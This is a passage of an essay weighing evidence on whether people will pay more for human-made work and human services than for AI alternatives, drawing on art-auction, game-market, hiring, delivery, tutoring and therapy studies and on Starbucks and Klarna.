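| Laboratory auction | 274 | One T-shirt per group | Part of the group, by die roll | Average rose from $1.12 to about $1.90 |
| Online sale with coin tosses | 446 | An art print | Up to three strangers, by coin toss | Average rose from $3.67 with one stranger at risk to $4.35 with three |
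| Anonymous online sale | 100 | An art print | 40 of the 100, at random | Median rose from $4 to $6 |

In the auction, every group had exactly one T-shirt, so scarcer shirts do not explain the higher bids. Excluding two people from a group of six raised bids about twice as much as adding two rivals to a group of four, although economists normally expect fewer bidders to bring lower bids. When the experimenter excluded the people who had said they wanted the shirt least, bids rose much less.

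The coin tosses showed more directly that buyers care about other people's unmet wishes. The figures in the table come from buyers who knew that the strangers wanted the print at least as much as they did. Buyers who knew that the strangers wanted it no more than they did offered about the same amount regardless of how many strangers might miss out.

In his essay, Imas writes that willingness to pay roughly doubled and that participants were anonymous. But the doubling came from the laboratory sale, where participants watched others in the room lose their bid sheets, and Imas and Madarasz suspect that this made the effect larger. In the anonymous online sale, the median offer rose by half, which is still a large increase for an identical print. When others could not buy, 53 per cent of people offered more and 22 per cent offered less.

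The experiments did not involve AI, and excluding people did not change who had made the shirt or the print. They are good evidence that people will pay for exclusivity, but a company can create exclusivity without employing anyone. The Chinese phone maker OnePlus sold its first flagship phone by collecting a long list of interested buyers and choosing a few of them at random. Exclusivity can also reduce the amount of work. If each print cost $2 or more to make, the seller in the online sale would have made more profit by turning away 40 of the 100 customers and making fewer prints.

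### One copy or many

Imas's evidence that a human maker strengthens the exclusivity premium comes from *Art and the Machine*, a March 2026 working paper he wrote with Graelin Mandel. The experiment had people bid for physical art prints and varied what they were told about AI's part in making the work and the number of copies. According to Imas's essay, being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of human-made work and 21 per cent to the value of AI-generated work.

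Imas described the result differently to Patel in June. He said that the comparison was between one copy and 500, and that the number of copies made no difference to what people would pay for the AI print. Perhaps the 21 per cent was too small to distinguish from chance, but he gave no margin of error. The written figures are more precise than his remark and less favourable to his argument. If an ordinary copy of either print were worth $10, the only copy would be worth $14.40 if a person had made it and $12.10 if AI had. Being unique would then add nearly half as much to the value of the AI print as to that of the human-made one.

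He also explains the result in two ways. In the essay he attributes it to exclusivity, while in the interview he says a print with 500 copies is worth less because the buyer no longer feels a connection with the artist. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the only copy of a print is both rarer and more personal than one of 500. Only the connection is likely to matter in care work.

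Another result from the same experiments may be a problem for Imas's argument. *Art and the Machine* found that even slight AI involvement sharply reduced bids, according to *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*. The doctor in Imas's example keeps a job by leaving nearly everything except the conversation to software. If patients reacted as the art buyers did, they would value that conversation less once they knew about the software. They may not react that way, because a patient has less reason to care who filled in the insurance form than a collector has to care who drew the picture.

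### Changing only the label

In most research on human and AI art, people rate works rather than buy them. Psychologists show everyone the same picture or poem, but tell some people that a person made it and others that AI did. Because the work is identical, any difference in the ratings must come from what people believe about the maker.

Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, ran six such experiments with nearly 3,000 people in all, according to Nautilus. In one, people valued art labelled as AI-made 62 per cent less, Columbia Business School reports. But people did not value human-made art more highly when nothing reminded them of AI. They seem to notice and reward the human maker mainly when they compare that person with a machine. Horton sees an opportunity for artists, who could raise their prices by reminding buyers how much of the competition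 comes from algorithms.

People rated art made by a human and an AI together below purely human work but above purely AI work. This penalty for using AI is smaller than the one in *Art and the Machine*, but in both cases people value the art less when the artist admits to using AI.

Researchers have repeated the basic result many times. In five studies of paintings and poems, which Columbia Business School also describes, Ponce de Leon and White found that people felt less awe and empathy when they believed AI had made the work. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* describes 16 experiments in which readers consistently rated creative writing lower when it carried an AI label. The label may even change what people see, since Dolan (2026) reports in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* that it affected how viewers judged a picture's colour and brightness. East Carolina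 University's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) reports that the university's business researchers also found that consumers prefer human-made art.

So people like a work less when they think a machine made it. But pictures on social media and in online shops often carry no reliable label, and people have to guess. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied those guesses in *Beauty Is Human*, using a 2024 test from the blog Astral Codex Ten with 24 pictures by human artists and 26 by AI. More than 11,000 people tried to say which were which and named their favourite picture. Their median score was 60 per cent, a little better than chance.

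People thought a human had made their favourite picture 77 per cent of the time, while other people who looked at the same pictures thought so 55 per cent of the time. After allowing for differences between pictures and between people, Chen and colleagues put the gap at 22 percentage points. The gap was about the same for AI pictures as for human ones, and it appeared for all 50 pictures. Among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI picture as their favourite, compared with 60 per cent of those with the highest opinion. Whatever their opinion of AI art, between a third and two fifths of people chose an AI picture that they believed a human had made.

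This may be because people enjoy a picture more if they think a person made it, or because they take their enjoyment as a sign that a person made it. Participants also named their favourite only after judging all 50 pictures, so some may have picked from the ones they had already called human. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who had written them. For each extra point on a seven-point scale, people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say that a human had written the poem. On average, they rated the AI poems higher than the human ones.

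People in this test associated work that moved them with a human maker, as Imas's argument requires. But AI work can also move people, and those who can't tell the difference will assume a human made it. A seller who didn't disclose using AI could then charge the premium for human work without paying an artist. The participants were volunteers from a blog's readership and paid nothing for the pictures, so the test doesn't show how large that premium would be.

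### What people say and what they pay

Surveys suggest that the human premium is common, but *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2024) shows only that most of its respondents liked the idea of paying for human effort. Of the 70 people surveyed, most of them students, 51 (72.9 per cent) said they would pay more for human-made creative work. Before answering, they had looked at works accompanied by signs of the effort behind them, which the researchers had included to influence how people saw the work. The question did not mention a price, and nobody had to pay anything, so the answers don't show how much the respondents would pay, or whether they would pay at all.

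Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the start of a short story and told some that a human had written it and others that AI had. Readers rated the story lower when they thought AI had written it. But the label made no difference to how much money they would pay or how much work they would do to read the rest, or to how long they spent reading.

*Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (Porter, 2025) reports that about 40 per cent of the participants said they would pay less for a story by AI, but they had paid just as much. Abel and Johnson conclude that many people are "unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are". They add that opinion could still turn against AI, as taste turned towards handicraft after industrialisation, and that the market might split between buyers who care how a work was made and buyers who care only about the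 result.

The experiment used a single story, and people who have read half a story may want to know the ending regardless of who wrote it. A reader choosing between two unopened books might care more about the author. Still, the results are a good reason to distrust the 72.9 per cent, and to be cautious about the conjoint analysis that Imas proposes if the patients in it only imagine paying for the nurse.

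### A market in computer games

Conlon and Schwardmann tested the human premium in a market where people both made and bought products. In three preregistered studies with 1,025 Americans, they examined whether people design better products than AI and whether buyers prefer human products regardless of quality.

In the first study, 296 people each designed three computer games. They started from a plain black-and-white game, such as one with falling blocks, and sent three messages to an AI coding agent, which rewrote the game after each one. They could play every new version before deciding what to change. For the AI-designed games, Conlon and Schwardmann asked another model to make the same starting game more creative, engaging and fun. It sent one message to the same coding agent and could not test or revise the result.

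The same people then became buyers. They tried a plain game and a new version of it, then said how much they would pay, up to a dollar, to play the new version for at least a minute. A random draw set the price, and the game's designer received the full amount the buyer had offered. Buyers offered an average of 37 cents for games by human designers and 47 cents for games by AI.

The second study brought in 180 professionals, including game developers, graphic designers and people who make online content. In the third, 549 new buyers valued games by the professionals, the amateurs and the AI. The professionals also lost to the AI, though by a smaller margin than the amateurs had in the first study. Buyers rated the AI's games as more fun, more creative and more polished. No group of outstanding human designers made games that beat the AI's best.

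One reason may be that the AI put more ideas into each game. Its single message averaged 235 words, while the professionals wrote 89 words over three messages and the amateurs wrote 60. Before they saw the AI's work, the amateurs predicted that its games would sell for 9 cents less than their own, and the professionals predicted 17 cents less. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read its idea for a game.

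People could still have kept a role if buyers cared enough about who designed the game. Conlon and Schwardmann told some buyers whether the designer was a person working with AI or an AI on its own, and told others nothing. Across all the studies, buyers who were told nothing offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for those a person designed with AI. Buyers who knew the designer offered 6.0 cents more, and the gap between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

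Informed buyers could later recall who had designed the game 93 per cent of the time, so they had not ignored the information. Uninformed buyers had not worked it out for themselves. On average, they put the chance that a human had designed a game at 59 per cent for the AI's games and 58 per cent for the human ones. In the third study, telling buyers that the designer would receive their money made no difference either.

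The experiment was not large enough to rule out a small human premium. A calculation from the statistics that Conlon and Schwardmann report suggests the label could have reduced the AI's lead by nearly 7 cents or increased it by about 5. A premium of 7 cents would be almost a fifth of the price of a human-designed game and about enough to cancel the AI's lead. In the first study alone, the AI's lead was smaller among informed buyers (7.5 cents) than among uninformed ones (11.8 cents), as Imas would predict, but the difference is well within the range of chance.

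Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge several limits. The prices were small, people played only briefly, and the designers spent minutes on a game where a real developer would spend weeks. They expect the results to apply to the kind of creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about scientific research, or about music and books, where a few stars earn most of the money. They also say that something stronger than a label, such as getting to know the maker, might bring out a preference for human work. But they point out that much of the set-up favoured the human designers. The AI had one attempt at each game, and the buyers in the first study had just designed games themselves, so they knew how much effort a game took.

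Four in five designers were at least moderately proud of their game, and nearly half said they had loved making it. After watching the AI design a game, the designers made games that buyers rated slightly higher, but took less pride in them. Even a job that people want to keep may therefore disappear, and buyers in this market gave no sign that they would pay extra to preserve it.

### Why the results differ

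The use of real money does not by itself explain the disagreement. Abel and Johnson found no human premium when they used it, while Mandel and Imas found that people paid more for human-made work. The products were very different, however. A buyer can hang an art print on a wall, tell visitors about the artist and know that few others have one. A minute of play leaves the buyer with nothing to keep or show, and the end of a short story is more like the game than the print. These three experiments are too few to settle the matter, but together they suggest that people pay more for human-made work when they can own and display it.

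The games also differed from the prints in how much of the work people had done. A person had described each human-designed game and an AI had programmed it, and the label said so. If even slight AI involvement spoils a work for buyers, neither kind of game in this market counted as fully human, and we would not expect buyers to pay a premium for either. A game programmed by hand might have sold for more. But Conlon and Schwardmann's version is a more realistic test of future work, since few people will design software without AI.

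Another possible reason is that people reward a human maker only when they have a machine to compare with, as Horton's experiments suggest. This does not explain the result for games, because the informed buyers each valued several games, some labeled as made by a person and others as made by AI alone.

Exclusivity may also matter. In *Art and the Machine*, people valued human work most when only one copy existed. An artist who sells 500 copies loses much of that advantage, but selling only one means earning a living from a single buyer. The experiments with the story and the game didn't promise exclusivity, so they tested the human premium without it. The games may be a better guide to ordinary creative jobs, where people make things for large audiences, and the prints a better guide to art galleries.

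*Valuing AI Art* (Heinrich et al., 2026) describes an experiment, registered in June, that could help separate these explanations. The researchers planned to auction artworks and mugs printed with poems to a broad online sample, telling only some bidders whether a human or an AI had made the picture or poem. People keep both kinds of object, but a mug is an ordinary product that few would buy for status. If bidders paid extra for a human poem on a mug, the human premium would extend beyond fine art.

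### Testing a nurse, a teacher or a therapist

None of these experiments involved nurses, teachers or therapists, and the results for prints and games are weak evidence of what people would pay for such workers.

Services also need a much larger premium than art prints do. If an hour with an AI tutor costs $2 and a human tutor will not work for less than $30, a premium of 44 per cent on the AI's price would add only 88 cents. The human tutor stays in work only if the parent will pay at least $28 more per hour for a person. An artist can spread the cost of a day's drawing over hundreds of prints, but a tutor who teaches one child at a time cannot. An experiment on services therefore has to measure the premium in dollars per hour of a person's time.

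Tutoring would be a good place to start because parents pay for it themselves, while insurers pay for much of nursing. Researchers could recruit several hundred parents with a wide range of incomes and give each of them money to spend or keep. Each child would have one trial lesson with an AI tutor and another with a person who used the same AI to plan the lesson and mark the work. Parents would then state the most they would pay for a term with each tutor, and a random draw would set the prices, as in the market for games.

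A parent might prefer the human tutor only because the child learned more, and that reason would disappear once the AI taught equally well. The researchers would therefore test the children at the end of the term. If the two groups had made equal progress, the researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of the parents, then ask all of them to bid again for the next term. Parents who still offered more for a human tutor after hearing the results would be paying extra because the tutor was human.

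The second round of bidding could also measure the value of a relationship. Some parents would bid for another term with the same tutor and others for a term with an equally qualified stranger. If parents bid much more for the tutor their child already knew, familiarity would matter as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest it might. The researchers could also limit each tutor to a few pupils and tell only some parents that other families had missed out. This news would raise bids if parents wanted exclusivity, but would make no difference if they just wanted attention for their child.

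Nursing and therapy are harder to study. The label experiments worked because a poem stays the same whoever's name is on it, but a nurse differs from a machine in voice, manner and physical presence, as well as in being human. Researchers could narrow the difference by having a nurse read an AI's explanation of a test result word for word to some patients, while others heard it from the AI. They would have to begin with routine results, because it would be wrong to choose at random whether a nurse or an AI explains a serious diagnosis.

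All these trials would need to last for months, because parents may change their minds about an AI tutor. Some may distrust it in the first week but be content with it by the third month, while others may be delighted at first and then find that their child has stopped paying attention.

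## Customers' choices when a machine is available

Coffee chains, taxi firms and recruiters already use machines for some of the work of dealing with people. We can learn things from their customers' and applicants' choices that we cannot learn from laboratory experiments, because these people were spending their own money or applying for real jobs. But it is hard to work out why they chose a person or a machine. A shopper who goes to a human cashier may prefer dealing with a person, or may just have a full trolley.

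### Starbucks

Imas begins his essay on the relational sector with Starbucks, which sells a standardised product and could have removed much of the labour from its stores years ago. According to Lichtenberg, the company cut staff and installed machines to protect its margins, then changed course because handwritten notes on cups, ceramic mugs and comfortable seats proved more valuable than efficiency. Imas said that baristas are not artists or performers, and that customers like dealing with other people.

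However, the machines that Starbucks stopped installing, the Siren system introduced in 2022, help baristas prepare drinks and food rather than serve customers. CBS News' *Starbucks' latest strategic pivot involves less automation, more baristas* reports that fewer than 10 per cent of the company's own American stores had the system when Brian Niccol, the chief executive, halted the rollout in spring 2025 and decided to hire more baristas instead. Customers at the counter ordered from a person before and after the change. Niccol was also testing an algorithm that decides the order in which baristas make drinks, and it had cut waiting times to under four minutes.

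More baristas also make the queue move faster. In early 2024, about one customer in seven or eight gave up on an order because the café was too busy, according to Fortune (2025). Most customers do not stay to chat. Niccol said at the end of 2025 that 40 per cent of orders came from the drive-through and another 30 per cent from the mobile app (Fortune, 2025). People who collect mobile orders benefit from a well-staffed store without talking to anyone.

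Sales have recovered since the change. Starbucks (2026) announced that between January and March 2026, sales at North American stores open for at least 13 months were 7.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, and transactions were 4.4 per cent higher. From July to September, sales at comparable US stores rose by 7.7 per cent, according to Durbin's *Starbucks says US sales remain a bright spot* (2026). But Xinhua's *Starbucks Q4 revenue falls 4.5 pct, net income surges 408.8 pct* (2026) shows that customers worldwide spent 5.2 per cent more per visit in that quarter and made only 1.8 per cent more purchases. Higher prices account for part of the extra spending per visit, and the company also credited its autumn drinks and matcha.

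Store closures probably improved the figures too. Starbucks closed 627 stores in North America and Europe in September 2025, and some of their customers must have moved to nearby branches, which would raise sales there without any change in service. It closed about 250 more in North America a year later. In a letter to staff about the later closures, *Creating Coffeehouses Customers Love and Partners are Proud of* (2026), Starbucks' chief operating officer attributes the recovery to faster and more consistent service as well as warmer coffeehouses.

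Customer Experience Dive reports that the company's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, fell to 8.2 per cent in early 2025, partly because of the cost of hiring extra staff. In North America the margin was still lower in early 2026 than a year before. By the July to September quarter, the worldwide margin had risen to 10.8 per cent, though lower restructuring costs explain some of the increase. The new approach may well pay for itself, but these accounts don't show how much customers value the conversation and how much they value getting their coffee on time.

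Starbucks is still open to automation. It introduced an AI stock-counting tool nationwide and then scrapped it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Why the Starbucks AI inventory tool failed at full scale*). A shift supervisor told Fortune (2026) that the tool miscounted, so stores ran short of what they needed. The tool failed because it was inaccurate, and customers had no part in the decision to scrap it. During its 2027 financial year, the company will begin testing AI that helps baristas enter drive-through orders while they talk to customers (Cansler, 2026, *4 operations moves behind Starbucks' 2027 growth plan*).

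Starbucks is also considering a "fast pass" for the drive-through. Bishop (2026), in *How a Starbucks drive-thru 'fast pass' could actually work*, explains that the app would recognise customers as they pull up, bring up their usual order and take the payment. Regular customers would then have little reason to speak to the barista. If they use the pass mainly to avoid the queue, that will be weak evidence of whether they like baristas. But if many use it when there is no queue, Imas's favourite example will look much weaker.

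### Jobs that outlived their machines

Ozimek bases his optimism on occupations that survived long after a machine could do the work. His main example is music. More than 200,000 Americans work as musicians or composers, which the Economic Innovation Group says is more than at any time since 1850, even though recordings of the best performers are nearly free. He said on the group's podcast that people like to watch a human play and enjoy not knowing what will come next.

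A reader of the essay objected that the population has grown much faster than the number of musicians, and the census figures support this. In 1900 the census counted about 92,000 musicians and music teachers among 76 million people, or roughly 120 for every 100,000. Ozimek's figure of 200,000 musicians in a population of about 340 million is roughly 60 for every 100,000. If his figure leaves out music teachers, the number of performers per head has probably still fallen, but by less than half.

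Incomes rose several times over in the same period. If live music behaved like Imas's relational goods, spending on it should have risen faster than incomes. It may have, because stars now charge far more for tickets, but the share of people working as musicians did not grow. Recordings took over most everyday listening, and people now pay extra for live music on some evenings. The taste for human performance has therefore lasted for more than a century while supporting a shrinking share of the workforce.

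Ozimek's example, waiters, is a much larger occupation. He writes that the job has been fully automated "on paper" for over a decade. In 2013 the restaurant chain Chili's put tablets in 125 of its restaurants so that diners could order and pay without a waiter, and thousands of restaurants now have them. Yet the United States still has 1.9 million waiters, and the government expects their number to fall by only 1 per cent over ten years.

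But a tablet cannot carry plates, clear a table or notice that a diner is waiting for a spoon, so most of those 1.9 million people would still have work even if every customer preferred the tablet. Olive Garden is better evidence that customers value human service. Its diners can use a tablet, but the chain still pays waiters to greet them and check on them when it could cut that service. Expensive restaurants rarely use tablets and tend to have more staff per table. This fits Imas's claim that richer people buy more human service, though diners who pay for a long evening may also care less about speed.

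Travel agents and cashiers provide weaker support. EIG counts 67,500 travel agents despite booking websites, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 124,000 in 2000. Those who remain probably handle complicated trips, where customers are paying for expertise. Self-checkout has not replaced the country's 3.2 million cashiers, but it automates little of their work, because customers do the scanning themselves. Some shoppers choose a cashier to avoid scanning, and others choose self-checkout to avoid a queue.

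Ozimek also recalls a local bar where customers poured their own beer. It closed after a few years, but bars close for many reasons, and he had never been to a bar of that kind.

In a few of Trammell's cases, people clearly prefer a human. A painting that had sold for $2 million as a Picasso lost its appeal to its owner in 2008 when it turned out to be a forgery, even though it looked genuine. Trammell accepts that people may always watch human chess players, but few people earn a living from chess or from making art as sought after as Picasso's.

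### Customers who chose the machine

The best evidence that people sometimes prefer a machine comes from job interviews in the Philippines. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff for large companies. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, a voice AI that said at the start it was an AI, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all hiring decisions. Of the applicants given a choice, 78 per cent picked the AI.

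Convenience was probably one reason applicants chose the AI, which could interview them whenever they liked, including straight after inviting them. Of the applicants who dealt with the firm remotely, 82 per cent chose the AI, compared with 69 per cent of those who walked in. If walk-in applicants gained less from flexible timing, convenience explains some of the preference but not most of it. Attitudes to AI made only a modest difference. Even among applicants who expected AI to affect them badly at work, 65 per cent chose it.

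Applicants also seem to have felt that the AI would judge them more fairly. In a follow-up survey, 3.3 per cent of those interviewed by the AI said the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 6.0 per cent of those interviewed by a person. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* lists fairness, standard questions and convenience as likely reasons for choosing the AI. Applicants found the AI less natural to talk to, but they were just as willing to recommend the firm.

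Applicants, however, want a job rather than an interviewer's company. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, which describes later work on the same experiment, treats the choice as strategic, with applicants picking the interviewer they expect to make them look stronger. Those who chose the AI had slightly lower scores on language and analytical tests. The AI did raise the chance of a job offer, from 8.7 to 9.7 per cent, and in a newer version of the paper Jabarian and Henkel (2026) found no decline in the productivity of the people hired. After the study ended, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the firm.

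About 5 per cent of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI. In *Better Together* (2025), a study of recruitment for four real job openings, only 1,108 of the 4,323 applicants invited to an AI interview completed it. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, which may have put off many of the others. The study did not invite a comparable group to a human interview of that length, so it does not show how many were put off by the AI rather than the length.

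Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Human or Robot?*, analysed deliveries to Chinese students from parcel stations on 32 university campuses, where students could pay for delivery by a courier or a small self-driving vehicle. Students collected 97 per cent of their parcels themselves. Robots carried 57 per cent of the 241,517 parcels that students had delivered.

Students were about 11 percentage points more likely to choose the robot for items they might want to keep private, such as condoms, sex toys and lingerie. Embarrassment could also give machines an advantage in parts of medicine, where patients may prefer to describe some symptoms to software. Bad weather made students less than 2 points more likely to choose a human courier, and the value of the package mattered even less. Li and colleagues write that a 1 per cent increase in value made students 0.97 per cent more likely to choose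 a robot, but their equation implies that doubling the value adds less than one percentage point.

Price mattered most. Four stations changed what they charged, and Li and colleagues compared each with stations that did not.

| Station | What changed | Effect on the robot's share of deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Courier's fee fell from 2 yuan to 1 | Down 27 points |
| 2 | Courier's fee fell from 1 yuan to nothing | Down 20 points |
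| 3 | Robot's fee rose from 2.2 yuan to 2.8 | Down 1 point |
| 4 | Robot's fee rose from 1.5 yuan to 2.5 | Down 15 points |

One yuan is about 14 American cents, so many of these students would switch between a person and a machine to save very little. Other things may have changed at each station at the same time, but the results make it unlikely that most students strongly preferred either one. Imas's argument predicts this indifference, because delivery is a commodity in his sense.

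Driverless taxis fit his argument less well, because some passengers pay extra to avoid a human driver. In spring 2025 the price-comparison app Obi found that a Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43 on average, while comparable rides cost $15.58 with Uber and $14.44 with Lyft. Passengers do not tip a driverless car, which narrows the gap. Some probably paid for the novelty, and others for a smooth ride or for not having to talk. Waymo also had few cars, so it could charge prices that only its keenest customers would pay.

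Imas never counted drivers as relational workers, but the taxi example shows that the human premium can be negative, a possibility he discusses less. The passenger may prefer not to have a stranger in the car, just as the student prefers that no stranger see what is in the parcel.

The delivery study also mentions research by Ma and colleagues, who found that customers in luxury settings liked service robots less because they wanted to feel superior to whoever was serving them. This motive is close to the desire for status that Imas relies on, and it is a less pleasant reason to employ people than the wish for company.

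### Companies that brought people back

Some companies have handed customer service to AI and then brought people back. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It also kept the assistant, which it said was doing the work of more than 850 agents by late 2025.

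Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs, saying a voice bot had reduced calls. Its staff union said that calls were rising, and the next month the bank apologised and let the workers stay. The bank had misjudged how much work the bot could do, and the episode is not evidence of what callers wanted.

Both reversals would probably be less likely with a better machine. Klarna's promise of a human on request could still last, but it needs far fewer people than answering every query did. That service could come to resemble the one at airlines, where passengers with higher status are more likely to get a human on the phone, even when software could find them a new flight faster. A human agent costs more, which may be why access to one works as a reward, but only a minority of customers can receive it.

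In some work, people have an advantage because of how they affect the person they are talking to. Jabarian and Henkel cite research that found AI debt collectors recovered less money than human ones. Borrowers may feel less bound by a promise made to a machine. The lender therefore has a reason to employ people, even though debtors would probably prefer the AI.

### Tutors, therapists and companions

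In the cases so far, human contact was at most a small part of what people were buying. It can be most of what they want from tutors, therapists and companions, and AI now competes for that part of the work too. When an interviewer asked Ozimek about people who find friendship or romance with AI, he said he would "take a dodge" on whether it was good, and talked instead about how automation could give nursing-home staff more time with residents.

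Tutoring is the easiest of these to measure, because researchers can test what students learned. In 2025 Google DeepMind and the education company Eedi ran a trial of online maths tutoring with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Some pupils chatted by text with a human tutor, and others with Google's LearnLM model while a human tutor checked each message. The tutors sent about three-quarters of the model's messages with almost no changes. Pupils helped by the model then solved 66 per cent of problems on the next topic, compared with 61 per cent for pupils helped only by human tutors.

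The trial was small, but it suggests that an AI can already teach about as well as a person in written chat, and today's models are stronger. However, the trial removed most of what a tutor in the room provides. A child may do the exercises because someone they know is sitting beside them and will be disappointed otherwise. Laurence Holt reported in *Education Next* in 2024 that only about 5 per cent of pupils used popular online maths programs for as long as their makers recommended. Those programs were far less responsive than a chatbot, but motivation may be a large part of what parents pay a tutor for. The tutor's advantage would then be in results, though, and an AI might one day match it.

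Therapy is a harder test for Imas, because he lists therapists among the durable jobs. In 2025, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth published the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. They gave 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders access to the chatbot, Therabot, for four weeks, and put 104 others on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51 per cent among users, much more than in the waiting group. Users spent an average of about six hours with Therabot and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients in other studies rate their bond with a human therapist.

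That last result is the most troubling for the relational argument, which holds that a machine cannot provide such a bond. But the trial compared Therabot's users with people on a waiting list, so it did not show that anybody would choose Therabot over a therapist, and clinical staff monitored the conversations for safety. Many people who need therapy cannot afford it or cannot find a therapist. Their alternative to the chatbot is no therapy, so a new user is not necessarily a client lost by a therapist. Still, Jasmine Sun's choice of Claude over a more expensive therapist shows that the two can be close enough substitutes for price to matter.

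Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues came closer to isolating people's preference for a human in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025). In nine studies with more than 6,000 people, participants described an experience and received a sympathetic reply written by AI. The researchers told some participants that a person had written it. Those participants found the reply more empathetic and supportive, especially when it expressed shared feeling and care. People also tended to choose a human over an AI when they wanted emotional support.

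The wording could not explain the difference, so this is good evidence for Imas's argument, in the kind of work where such evidence matters most. Participants valued a reply more if they thought somebody had taken the trouble to care about them. But Rubin and colleagues also found that people thought less of a reply if they suspected a human had used AI to write it. Art buyers reacted to AI involvement in much the same way, and patients may too if a nurse reads out kind words that software prepared.

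AI companions are available at any hour, cost little and never get bored, so people may use them even if they would prefer a friend. In a 2025 survey of American teenagers by Common Sense Media, a non-profit group that studies children's use of technology, 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and about a third had used one for social contact or relationships. Nearly a third found these conversations at least as satisfying as talking to real friends, but 80 per cent spent more time with friends than with AI companions.

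It is hard to tell whether heavy chatbot users are replacing human company or never had much. In a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI with nearly 1,000 people, those who used ChatGPT most each day were lonelier at the end and socialised less. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Friends do not charge for their time, so a teenager who talks to an AI instead of a friend puts nobody out of work. Jobs could be threatened later if people who are used to such conversations see less reason to pay for a counsellor or for a companion for an elderly parent.

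### Whether the next generation will care

Jason Abaluck, an economist at Yale, thinks that future generations will care less about having humans involved. His objection applies to nearly all the evidence for the relational sector, which comes from people who grew up when only humans could teach, console or diagnose. They may distrust a machine doctor as some people once distrusted cash machines.

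The delivery data offer some support. Students who had used a robot for their previous parcel were about 25 percentage points more likely than new customers to choose a robot, and those who had used a courier were about 50 points less likely. This pattern could come from habit or from lasting differences in taste, with students who like robots choosing them each time, and Li and colleagues' estimate does not separate the two. The teenagers with AI companions are also weak evidence, because they may want different things when they have children or fall ill.

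Live music is the best evidence against Abaluck. Everyone now alive grew up with recordings, and people still pay to hear a mediocre band in a bar. Recordings changed what people expected to hear from live performers, and how often, without destroying the taste for them. If teaching and nursing go the same way, later generations might still want a person for the first day of school or a frightening diagnosis and be happy with software the rest of the time.

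## Surveys: which jobs people want humans to keep, and what economists expect

For most of the jobs on Imas's list, nobody yet sells a machine version as good as a person, so researchers can't observe which one customers would choose. They have to ask people to imagine such a machine.

### Jobs that people would keep for humans

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations for *Performance or Principle*, a working paper from October 2025. Each respondent read short official descriptions of ten randomly chosen jobs and said whether AI, with its current abilities, should take over the core tasks of each job or help workers do them. Respondents then answered again, imagining an AI that did those tasks better than people and at a much lower cost.

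Most raters supported full automation in 30.0 per cent of occupations with today's AI and in 58.3 per cent with better and cheaper AI, according to *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), a set of seminar slides that quotes the paper in detail. Support for AI as a tool that helps workers was 94 to 96 per cent, according to *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business.

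Friis and Riley also used seven statements to look for moral objections. One was that the job should stay off-limits to machines however advanced AI becomes, and another was that the respondent would feel betrayed to find AI doing it. They averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 7 and counted an occupation as off-limits only if the whole margin of error around its average lay above the midpoint. About 12 per cent of occupations, or roughly 110, qualified. They include clergy, childcare workers and therapists, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, and athletes, according to Search Engine Journal.

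Each occupation had only about 25 raters, so these margins are wide. If raters typically differed from the average by 1.8 points, an occupation would need an average of about 4.7 to qualify. The 12 per cent therefore includes only the clear cases, and a larger survey would probably find more. We also shouldn't make much of any single occupation's result, since one vote out of 25 can change whether there is a majority.

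In about 28 per cent of occupations, the majority opposed full automation in the first round of questions but supported it in the second, when the machine was described as better and cheaper, so the earlier resistance was mainly about quality or cost. If none of the off-limits occupations had majority support, then in another 30 per cent or so most people still opposed full automation but did not clearly think it immoral. Some of them may enjoy dealing with a person, while others may worry about the workers or doubt that the machine would really be better. The ratings do not show which of these reasons applies.

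### How this compares with Imas's list

Childcare workers, therapists and clergy are on both the survey's off-limits list and Imas's list, counting his "spiritual guides" as clergy. Athletes are close to his live performers. The Harvard Business School AI Institute says the off-limits jobs tend to involve caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking or spiritual leadership, which is close to Imas's idea of work in which the human is the product. People were readier to let AI replace cashiers than the technology allowed, and Imas does not list cashiers.

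But people also objected to AI fraud examiners, even though nobody hires a fraud examiner for companionship. They may dislike the idea of a machine deciding whom to accuse. Imas's craft brewers and bespoke tailors are in the opposite position. Few people are likely to think machine-brewed beer is immoral, so brewers have to rely on drinkers who prefer handmade beer.

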